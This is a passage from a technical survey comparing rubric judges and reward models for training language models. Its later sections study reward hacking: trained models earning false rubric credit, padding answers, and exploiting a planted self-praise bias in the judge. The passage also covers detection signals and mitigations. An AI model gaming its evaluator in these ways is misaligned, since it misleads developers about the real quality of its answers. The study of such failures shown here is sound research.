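Developers can check either an edited rubric or a retrained reward model by comparing the old and new verdicts on stored responses, and they can restore the earlier version of either one. With a rubric, the editor can also see which sentence changed and guess where problems are likely. After the edit about unrequested content, for instance, it makes sense to check warnings and replies to lonely users. With a retrained model, the only such clue is the new training data.

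Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that the effect of changing a rule written in ordinary language is hard to predict, because the judge has to interpret it. Experiments by Weng and colleagues support this, since rewording a policy sometimes changed as many verdicts as softening it did. A rubric edit is probably easier to check than retraining a reward model, but it can still introduce an unknown bias.

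### Matching one panel's judgements

Lin and colleagues compared GrowLoop with nine other methods on 355 pairs of replies from 132 conversations, using only replies that all three of their experts had rated the same way. In some pairs one reply was rated higher, and in others the two were tied.

The comparison uses three measures. Tie-aware accuracy is the share of all pairs, including ties, on which the method matches the experts' result. Pair accuracy leaves out pairs the experts rated as ties and gives the method half a point whenever it calls a tie. Rank correlation compares the method's ordering of the replies within a conversation with the experts' ordering, and a negative value means the method tends to reverse the experts' order.

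| Method | Built from this panel's ratings? | Tie-aware accuracy | Pair accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrowLoop | Yes | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Yes | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Auto-Rubric | Yes | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Arena-Hard prompt | No | 0.27 | 0.43 | −0.17 |
| Language model without a rubric | No | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| MT-Bench prompt | No | 0.23 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
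| Skywork-Reward-V2 | No | 0.22 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| RM-R1 | No | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| OpenRubric-Judge | No | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.49 |

The remaining method, a language model with three examples in its prompt, reached 0.37, 0.57 and 0.09.

Tie-aware accuracy makes the gap between GrowLoop and the reward models look larger than it is. RM-R1 always picks a winner, and Skywork-Reward-V2 almost never gives two replies the same score. Dividing their tie-aware accuracy by their pair accuracy suggests that only about 58% of the pairs had a winner, so a judge that never called a tie would score at most about 0.58. GrowLoop gives each reply one of the same three grades that the experts used, so two replies can easily tie. A developer could let a reward model call ties too by treating small score differences as ties, with a threshold chosen on the experts' ratings.

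Pair accuracy, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two replies, is a fairer test of the reward models. GrowLoop still beats Skywork-Reward-V2 by 0.87 to 0.39, but its lead over Inverse Constitutional AI shrinks to 0.02, or about four pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI achieved this with eight short rules extracted from the same ratings, compared with GrowLoop's 18 weighted dimensions.

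In the table, accuracy varies more clearly with the data a method used than with whether it was a rubric judge or a reward model. OpenRubric-Judge, a model trained to judge by written criteria, did worst, so explicit criteria can't be what made GrowLoop accurate. The three methods with a pair accuracy of 0.70 or more all extracted their rules from 50 conversations that this panel had rated. Lin and colleagues show the rules that Inverse Constitutional AI and Auto-Rubric produced from those conversations, but they don't mention tuning either reward model on the same conversations.

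RM-R1's score of 0.25 is also too low to be random, since guessing would give 0.5. Reversing all its verdicts would give 0.75, which is better than Auto-Rubric, so the verdicts evidently tracked a real difference between the replies, but in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on length. They say that both reward models were trained on general preferences for helpful answers, which favour completeness and detail, while their experts wanted short replies from a voice companion. The test conversations probably magnified the effect, because GrowLoop generates them with ten kinds of trap, one of which is meant to elicit an overlong answer to a simple question. The conversations were also in Chinese, which may have affected some methods more than others.

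A fairer experiment would train Skywork-Reward-V2 further on the same ratings. The 50 conversations, with four replies each, provide at most 300 pairs, and fewer once ties are excluded. That may be too few for a reward model to learn 18 dimensions, but it might be enough for it to learn that this panel dislikes long replies. The existing comparison shows that a judge fitted to a panel's preferences beats reward models fitted to other people's, but it is weak evidence about which kind of judge would do better with the same data.

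### Matching a general standard

The order reverses on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. For most prompts it sets one good response against three worse ones, so guessing earns about 25%. Its six categories are factuality, precise instructions (such as an exact number of paragraphs), mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the user's topic) and ties, which are questions with several equally good answers. Chen and colleagues published these results with RACE:

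| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety | Ties | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 83.1 | 67.8 | 97.3 | 83.1 | 99.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 39.1 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 66.1 |
| RACE | 49.2 | 42.9 | 60.2 | 34.3 | 41.6 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 30.6 | 43.5 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 32.6 | 39.1 | 46.3 | 35.0 |

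Skywork-Reward-V2 leads every category of RewardBench 2 by a wide margin, although it matched the expert panel in GrowLoop poorly. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a response is correct, safe and on topic, and preferences for helpful answers are good training for that. The GrowLoop panel judged whether a reply sounded like a person. Each test favours the evaluator whose training was closest to the standard used to label it.

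The tests also differ in which model applies the rubric. GrowLoop's judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the strongest models available at the time. RACE and EvoLM use a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to call hundreds of times per training step. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 apply the same kind of rubrics, RACE's average rose from 49.2 to 65.7. The weak judge therefore accounts for nearly half of RACE's gap to Skywork-Reward-V2. Poor criteria may explain much of the rest, since judges in RubricBench did far better with human rubrics than with their own.

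The figure for Rubric-ARM may also be too low. Its developers, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), report 89.4 for focus and 41.9 for precise instructions in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared with 66.1 and 39.1 in the table above. Rubric-ARM consists of one model that writes rubrics and another that applies them. The difference would be explained if Chen and colleagues used only its rubrics and had their small judge apply them, but they don't say which judge they used. Skywork-Reward-V2 is ahead in both categories even on Xu and colleagues' figures.

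Other rubric systems have done much better on the same benchmark. Jia and colleagues reported 90.7% for their Open Rubric System, and Xie and colleagues reported 82.3% for Auto-Rubric with a 32-billion-parameter judge. These set-ups may differ from the one Chen and colleagues used, so the figures don't establish that rubrics can outscore Skywork-Reward-V2, but they make it unlikely that rubric judges are limited to 56%.

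A high score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well for training. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores high on the benchmark but produced the weakest trained model in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

### Judging writing

Neither test establishes how well the two approaches judge subjective quality in general. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence from WritingPreferenceBench, a set of human preferences between pieces of writing such as fiction, poetry and advertisements. None of the reward models or rubric judges they compared was trained on it, so no method had the advantage GrowLoop had on its own panel.

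Rubric-ARM matched people's choices on 63.2% of the pairs, against 59.8% for the better of two RM-R1 models and 53.1% for the better of two older Skywork models. Claude Opus 4, which reasoned but had no rubric, reached 61.0%. The comparison didn't include Skywork-Reward-V2. These results modestly support written criteria in matters of taste. But guessing would get about half the pairs right, so even the best of these judges missed most of what drove people's choices.

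### Data

Rubric methods can need very few human judgements. GrowLoop used 200 rated replies and Inverse Constitutional AI can work with 65 pairs, whereas training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels.

Yang and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics from about 3,000 examples. For each example, a language model analysed both responses in a preference pair, quoting passages as evidence, and another step condensed the differences into a few criteria. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge that followed it picked the response people had preferred. With rubrics from the trained model, an untrained judge of 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.9% for the older Skywork model of the same size and 83.5% for RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters.

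However, rubric-based systems need fewer new labels partly because their judge is a language model already trained on a large amount of human feedback. That training covers most of what people want from an answer, so the new labels only have to cover where this task differs. A reward model built on an existing reward model could benefit in the same way. Rubric-ARM, which trains its judge as well as its rubric writer, uses several large preference datasets and so loses much of the reduction in labels.

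### Cost and speed

A scalar reward model processes a response once and outputs a single number, without generating any text. A rubric judge usually has to write out its findings token by token, which takes much longer. It may also need a model call to write the rubric, and its prompt has to include the criteria every time.

The number of model calls a rubric judge needs depends on its design. To score eight answers to one question, a reward model makes eight passes, one per answer. A judge with a shared rubric needs one call to write the rubric and eight to apply it, and Chen and colleagues use this design in RACE to limit computation. If the judge scores each of ten criteria in a separate call, scoring alone takes 80 calls. RLCER, another system in their comparison, writes a rubric for each answer and has the judge score every answer with every rubric, which takes 64 judge calls.

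Xu and colleagues give the following times for 100 comparisons:

| Judge | Seconds |
|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7B | 26 |
| Rubric-ARM, two 8B models | 34 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 105 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 171–260 |
| RM-R1, 14B | 323–382 |

Xu and colleagues took the times for JudgeLRM and RM-R1 from an earlier paper, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. The comparison between Rubric-ARM and its predecessor, Rubric-RM, is more reliable. Rubric-ARM is about three times as fast because it writes shorter rubrics. Shorter rubrics don't necessarily make a judge less accurate. When Yang and colleagues removed one to three criteria from rubrics that mostly had seven or more and retrained the judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. Xu and colleagues didn't time a scalar reward model, but it should be faster than any judge in the table because it generates no text.

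Turning the rubric into a computer program removes the need for a judge model. Dhole and colleagues had language models write such programs, and the fastest averaged 0.0088 seconds per evaluation, while a judge with 30 billion parameters took 1.688 seconds with the original rubric. At those rates, and with evaluations run one after another, the 320,000 scores in one of Gunjal and colleagues' training passes would take 47 minutes with the program and more than six days with the judge.

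Speed matters much less outside training. A developer comparing two chatbots on 500 questions needs only 1,000 scores, which even a slow judge could produce in an hour or two.

### Consistency

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect the scores. It also gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. Judges that compare two responses don't have these advantages. In tests by Xu and colleagues, RRM-7B, a judge that reasons without a rubric, was right 75.8% of the time on one benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6% when the order was reversed.

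Across six benchmarks, changing the order of the responses changed accuracy by an average of 22.1 points for RRM-7B, about 5 to 6 points for RM-R1, 2.5 points for Rubric-RM and 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM. These are net changes, so verdicts that flipped in opposite directions cancel out. Rubric judges were steadier, but Xu and colleagues credit some of Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the responses during training, which would presumably also help a judge without a rubric.

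Rubric-ARM also samples its judgements at random, so repeated runs can differ. A majority vote among five judgements raised its average accuracy on ten tests from 74.8% to 76.2%, but took up to five times as much computation. A reward model gains nothing from such a vote because its answer would be the same each time. But consistency is only valuable if the standard is right, since a reward model that always prefers the longer reply is also consistent.

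### Designs in between

Several systems combine written criteria with learned weights. They keep different properties:

| Design | Written reasons | Separate scores | Rules people can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Yes | Not necessarily | No lasting text |
| Rubric-ARM | Yes | Findings on each criterion, then one verdict | Only for one prompt at a time |
| ArmoRM | No | Yes | Weights, but not the meaning of a dimension |
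| Distilled rubric judge | Only if trained to write them | Yes | Only by retraining |
| Rubric as a program | A record of each check | Yes | Yes, for people who read code |

None of them is evolvable by itself, because a surrounding system would have to detect new failures and start the update. The criteria in RM-R1 and Rubric-ARM come indirectly from human choices, so they are partly tacit-aware. Whether distilled judges and programs are tacit-aware depends on where the original rubric came from.

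When a prompt is conversational, **RM-R1** writes criteria, then assesses both responses and names a winner. For reasoning problems, it solves the problem itself before comparing the responses. Training rewards it when its verdict matches the label. A reader can see the criteria behind each verdict, but the model writes new ones every time, so correcting them has no effect on the next comparison. The result on GrowLoop's conversations shows that a judge can write criteria and still apply a standard unsuited to the task.

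**Rubric-ARM** divides this work between two models. A generator with parameters θ_r reads the prompt x and writes a rubric r. A judge with parameters θ_j reads the rubric and both responses, and gives a verdict o. Training looks for the parameters that make the verdict match the human label o* as often as possible:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(o = o^*)\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x;\, \theta_r), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r;\, \theta_j)$$

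Here π is each model's probability of producing a particular text, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. A rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to the right verdict; nobody labels the rubrics themselves. The generator can't tailor a rubric to the winning response because its only input is the prompt.

Training the rubric generator and the judge together would be unstable, so Xu and colleagues alternate between them, starting with the judge. If the judge were right only 60% of the time when given a good rubric, the generator would get no reward for that rubric 40% of the time. A more accurate judge makes the reward less noisy. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, and accuracy on precise instructions from 41.9% to 24.4%.

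In one example from the Rubric-ARM paper, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. JudgeLRM preferred a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a strict rule that the response must address thumb wars, and its judge chose the right answer. A person could correct such a rule before the judge applies it, which isn't possible in the same way with a scalar reward model. The correction would apply only to that prompt, though, because the general standard for writing rubrics is in the generator's weights.

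**ArmoRM**, from 2024, approaches the problem from the side of the reward model. It predicts a score for each of several named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network chooses their weights according to the prompt:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, r_j(x, y)$$

where r_j is the score for quality j and g_j is its weight. Someone who thinks the model overvalues one quality can reduce that weight without retraining. But nobody can redefine "correctness" by editing a sentence, since the definition comes from the ratings that the model learned to predict. ArmoRM is therefore dimensional but only slightly editable, and its names may promise more than its scores deliver.

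**Distillation** trains a small model to reproduce the scores of a finished rubric judge. Lin and colleagues propose this because calling a strong judge for every score accounts for most of the cost of running GrowLoop. Their small model would learn the judge's score on each dimension along with its reasoning. They expect each dimension to correspond to a separate part of the model, so that editing one rule would require retraining only that part.

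They haven't built this model, and its parts may be hard to separate. Models that predict several scores usually share most of their network, so retraining the model on a new rule for length could also change its scores for empathy. Freezing the shared network would prevent this, but then the length part might not be able to learn a very different rule. In either case, the original judge would have to rescore the training replies under the new rule. A distilled scorer could also pick up biases of its own. For example, if the judge usually gives short replies high marks, the scorer may learn to count words. Regularly comparing it with the original judge would catch some of these errors. The developer could still change the weights between dimensions immediately.

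**Programs** are fast without learning anything from the judge's scores. In *ExecRubrics*, a language model reads the criteria once and writes a scoring function for each. The function can contain conditions that a weighted sum can't express. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, it can reward alternatives to penicillin and subtract points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. Dhole and colleagues measured how often each method preferred the better of two responses:

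| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (assistant replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Written rubric, 30B judge | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Program by GPT-5.5 | 53% | 81% | 64% |
| Program by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48% | 82% | 75% |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 76% | 65% |

On arguments and assistant replies, the programs did at least as well as the 30-billion-parameter judge, though the results depended on which model wrote the code. On the medical questions, neither the programs nor the judge did much better than guessing. A program can check whether a reply contains a word such as "ambulance" more easily than it can check whether the advice is sound.

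Programs are the easiest of these designs to edit predictably, because the same code always gives the same result. They can still contain mistakes. In one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's functions, the stated maximum was 20 points but the available points added up to 19. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model trained against such a program could learn to trigger its checks without improving its answers.

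## Training a model against written criteria

A judge that ranks ordinary responses well can still be a poor one to train against. Training changes the model in whatever way raises its score, so the judge soon has to score responses unlike those it was tested on, many of which it will score too generously. This leads to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. With a rubric judge, this can happen because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, an error that a better judge model can make less often. It can also happen because the rubric omits something that matters, which a better judge model can't fix.

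### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which of a judge's errors do the most damage. In theory, a fully trained model gives response y to prompt x with probability

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,\,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where r is the judge's score, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β determines how closely the trained model has to stay to the original. A smaller β means more pressure to score highly. Because of the exponential, high-scoring responses become far more common and low-scoring ones almost disappear, so it hardly matters if the judge ranks the low-scoring ones badly.

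Suppose one judge ranks the better half of the original model's responses correctly but reverses the order of the worse half. A second judge ranks the worse half correctly and reverses the better half. Each picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time, so a test of accuracy on ordinary responses can't tell them apart. But the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive predicts very different trained models. Here quality is the share of the original model's responses that the trained model's responses beat on average:

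| β | Judge wrong about the worse half | Judge wrong about the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 51% |

With the second judge, quality rises and then falls almost back to its initial 50%, while the judge's scores keep rising. Real judges' errors are less regular, but the example shows why a developer should test a judge on very good responses as well as typical ones.

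### Over-optimisation of learned scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured this rise and fall for learned reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, optimised against other reward models, and checked the results with the gold one. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they tried both reinforcement learning and picking the highest-scoring of many responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold score rose with the square root of the distance from the original model and then declined.

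*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model being trained learned this pattern and kept apologising until training collapsed.

Some researchers expect rubrics to prevent reward hacking. Yang and colleagues make this part of their case for CDRRM, and Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, attribute the resistance to hacking to the way a rubric breaks quality into parts. Both groups base their arguments on how the methods work. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true standard that the criteria fail to capture. They use the proof to argue against scalar reward models, but it concerns lists of criteria, so it is at least as strong an argument against rubrics.

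### Crediting criteria that a response doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics directly at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. They used either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong) as the training judge and kept everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

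Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, the panel unanimously rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N\, J}{\sum w\, N}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria. N is 1 if the judge credits a criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, J is 1 if all three panel models reject it, and w is its weight. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

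| Domain | Weak judge, first to last check | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The problem isn't limited to small models. When 14- and 32-billion-parameter models replaced the original one, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate could rise even if the model wasn't getting better at fooling the judge. Once the model has made most of the real improvements it can, the judge's usual mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit it gives. But under the weak judge, the model did get worse after step 200. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by that step, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

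The two judges had performed much more similarly on ordinary responses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on about 3,200 criterion-level decisions, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. They differed by only about four points on that test, but threefold in false credit by the end of training. The panel's members scored 79.7 to 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct.

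The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for two things and the response contains one |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The response recommends a treatment but never gives the required reason |
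| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The response covers the topic but doesn't make the specific claim |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer errors of the same kinds. Developers could prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria, which is cheaper than using a stronger judge.

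### What the rubric leaves out

Even under the strong judge, the medical model improved on the rubric while getting worse in other ways. The panel models compared its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. When they had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

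| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to errors or content it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for what to include but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for what to avoid. Listing the facts a good answer includes is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain the model with more criteria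 about what to avoid.

The judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions named the five specific qualities in the table, asked for special attention to factual correctness, and told them to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. These instructions were in effect a short general rubric that stressed what the training rubrics neglected. The experiment therefore shows that two standards disagree, but not which is right, because no people took part in the comparison. Still, few people would want a medical chatbot that makes more factual mistakes in exchange for more complete answers.

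*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared models before and after rubric training, using two judges that were given no rubric. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. On writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. On science, Luna preferred the original in 90% of pairs, but DeepSeek did so in only 1%. The medical result therefore also appears when the judges have no rubric, but it doesn't extend to every subject.

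### Earning points from easy criteria

The same paper argues that the main problem is the weighted sum, not missing criteria, because several easy successes can offset a serious failure. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the response gets the important decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

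The incentive was visible before any training. In answers to 300 medical cases, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rephrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

ProRubric groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each. One is hard, recognising an emergency, and the other two are easy. Under a weighted sum, a response that meets only the easy ones earns 2 points. Under ProRubric it earns nothing, so recognising the emergency as well would add all 3 points. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit, for instance if the response delays urgent care.

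Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, and raised the score on the prompt-specific criteria to 35.0. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the loss. So the way the points add up matters, but most of the loss remained after changing it, and omissions may account for much of the rest.

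One weakness of ProRubric is that its judge gives a single verdict for each group of criteria, which makes the group a compound criterion. The most common error in the Scale AI study was counting a compound criterion as met when only part of it was. It would probably be safer for the judge to check each criterion separately and for code to decide whether the group passes.

### Easier to game, or easier to catch

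These experiments show that breaking quality into criteria doesn't prevent reward hacking, but not whether rubrics are easier or harder to game than learned reward models. A fair test would train the same model separately against each kind of judge and track both runs with the same outside standard. Mahmoud and colleagues and ProRubric trained only against rubrics. RACE comes closest to a direct comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2 produced the weakest trained model of the methods it compared, but RACE didn't measure how much of each score came from gaming.

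A better argument for rubrics is that they make gaming easier to catch, at least when the judge is at fault. A stronger judge can check each credited criterion against the response, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found and classified the false credits. A learned score has no list of criteria to check, so someone has to read the responses and notice the apologies.

This advantage disappears when the rubric omits something. A response may then meet every criterion the judge credits, and the problem shows up only when someone applies a different standard. A developer also needs such a standard to catch a model that games a learned reward model.

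Reading the rubric also doesn't reveal the judge model's own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a rubric judge to study how models learn to exploit them. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and also recorded the score without the bonus. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, this began around step 116 for a bias towards certain words, step 301 for a format and step 478 for self-praise. Exploitation started earlier when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good responses, presumably because training was reinforcing it anyway.

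On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. Both training runs used the same rubric, so nobody could have found the difference by reading it. The bonus for self-praise was large, so natural biases may do less damage.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They show the trained model the rubric, sample answers from it, and measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

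$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The difference is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Under the weak judge, it stopped improving or reversed partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop. It can't detect omissions, though, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy the rubric.

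### Dropping criteria at random

The most direct remedy for judging errors is to train with a stronger judge, but this is expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used for checking, cost at least 20 times as much. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, its score from Sonnet on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the Sonnet score fell 22 points from its peak.

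Rubric dropout keeps the judge and the criteria but leaves a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here s is the judge's verdict on a criterion, w is the criterion's weight, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. The same criteria count for all responses to a prompt, so the responses' scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge and leaves the rubric's text unchanged, unlike systems that rewrite criteria during training.

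Counting each criterion only some of the time might help because it makes the reward for a shortcut less reliable, even though the shortcut earns the same share of the reward on average. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first response's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. The model should therefore learn more slowly from tricks that satisfy one criterion than from broad improvements. Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

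These are Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600, with none, about 30% or about 50% of the criteria left out:

| Model | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in medicine are too small to rely on. Yang and colleagues repeated the 50% run for the 4-billion-parameter medical model and got 23.1 instead of 26.2, which eliminates the gain. They ran most of the other settings only once. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though that model lost 16 points after its peak.

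Dropout also hardly changed the best score each model reached. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, ten points above its average late in training with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak, and dropout is more useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also lowered the medical score, from 28.2 to 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to game those criteria.

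Dropping near-duplicate criteria together, so that one can't keep rewarding a behaviour while the other is absent, raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs that didn't drop near-duplicates together. The stronger one scored higher than both runs that did.

### Checking criteria with code

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce judging errors by leaving less for the judge to decide. Their method, RLR³, trains models that answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response and code compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value instead. A judge model scores the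 remaining criteria against a written reference. Neither model is given the image, because a model that had it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave that answer.

A response that fails one of the rubric's essential criteria, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of 0.

Yu and colleagues tested the reward on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately defective ones, removing one safeguard at a time. The last four columns give the rate at which it wrongly credited criteria in each kind of defective response:

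| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Designed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No limits on evidence | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No check by code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Testing only on ordinary responses would have favoured the version without code, even though that version was easier to fool than the full one in every category. The differences are modest, but training can reinforce the same false credit thousands of times. Even with every safeguard, the reward wrongly credited criteria at a rate of 18% in responses designed to fool it.

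Across 15 benchmarks, models trained with RLR³ scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. That baseline had no rubric, so the gain could come from the additional criteria rather than the safeguards. Code could check about 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data because most of the questions had definite answers. It would be able to check far fewer in a rubric for medical advice or conversation.

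### Criteria for the best responses

Dropout and code cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. Zhang and colleagues look for missing criteria among the best responses, where their theory predicts that errors matter most. They collect responses from strong models, score them with the current rubric, and have a language model compare the top two and write criteria that capture the differences. Repeating this adds distinctions that the first draft of the rubric missed.

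They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with different versions of the rubrics and compared the results with the finished Qwen3-8B model:

| Training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a strong model's responses | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
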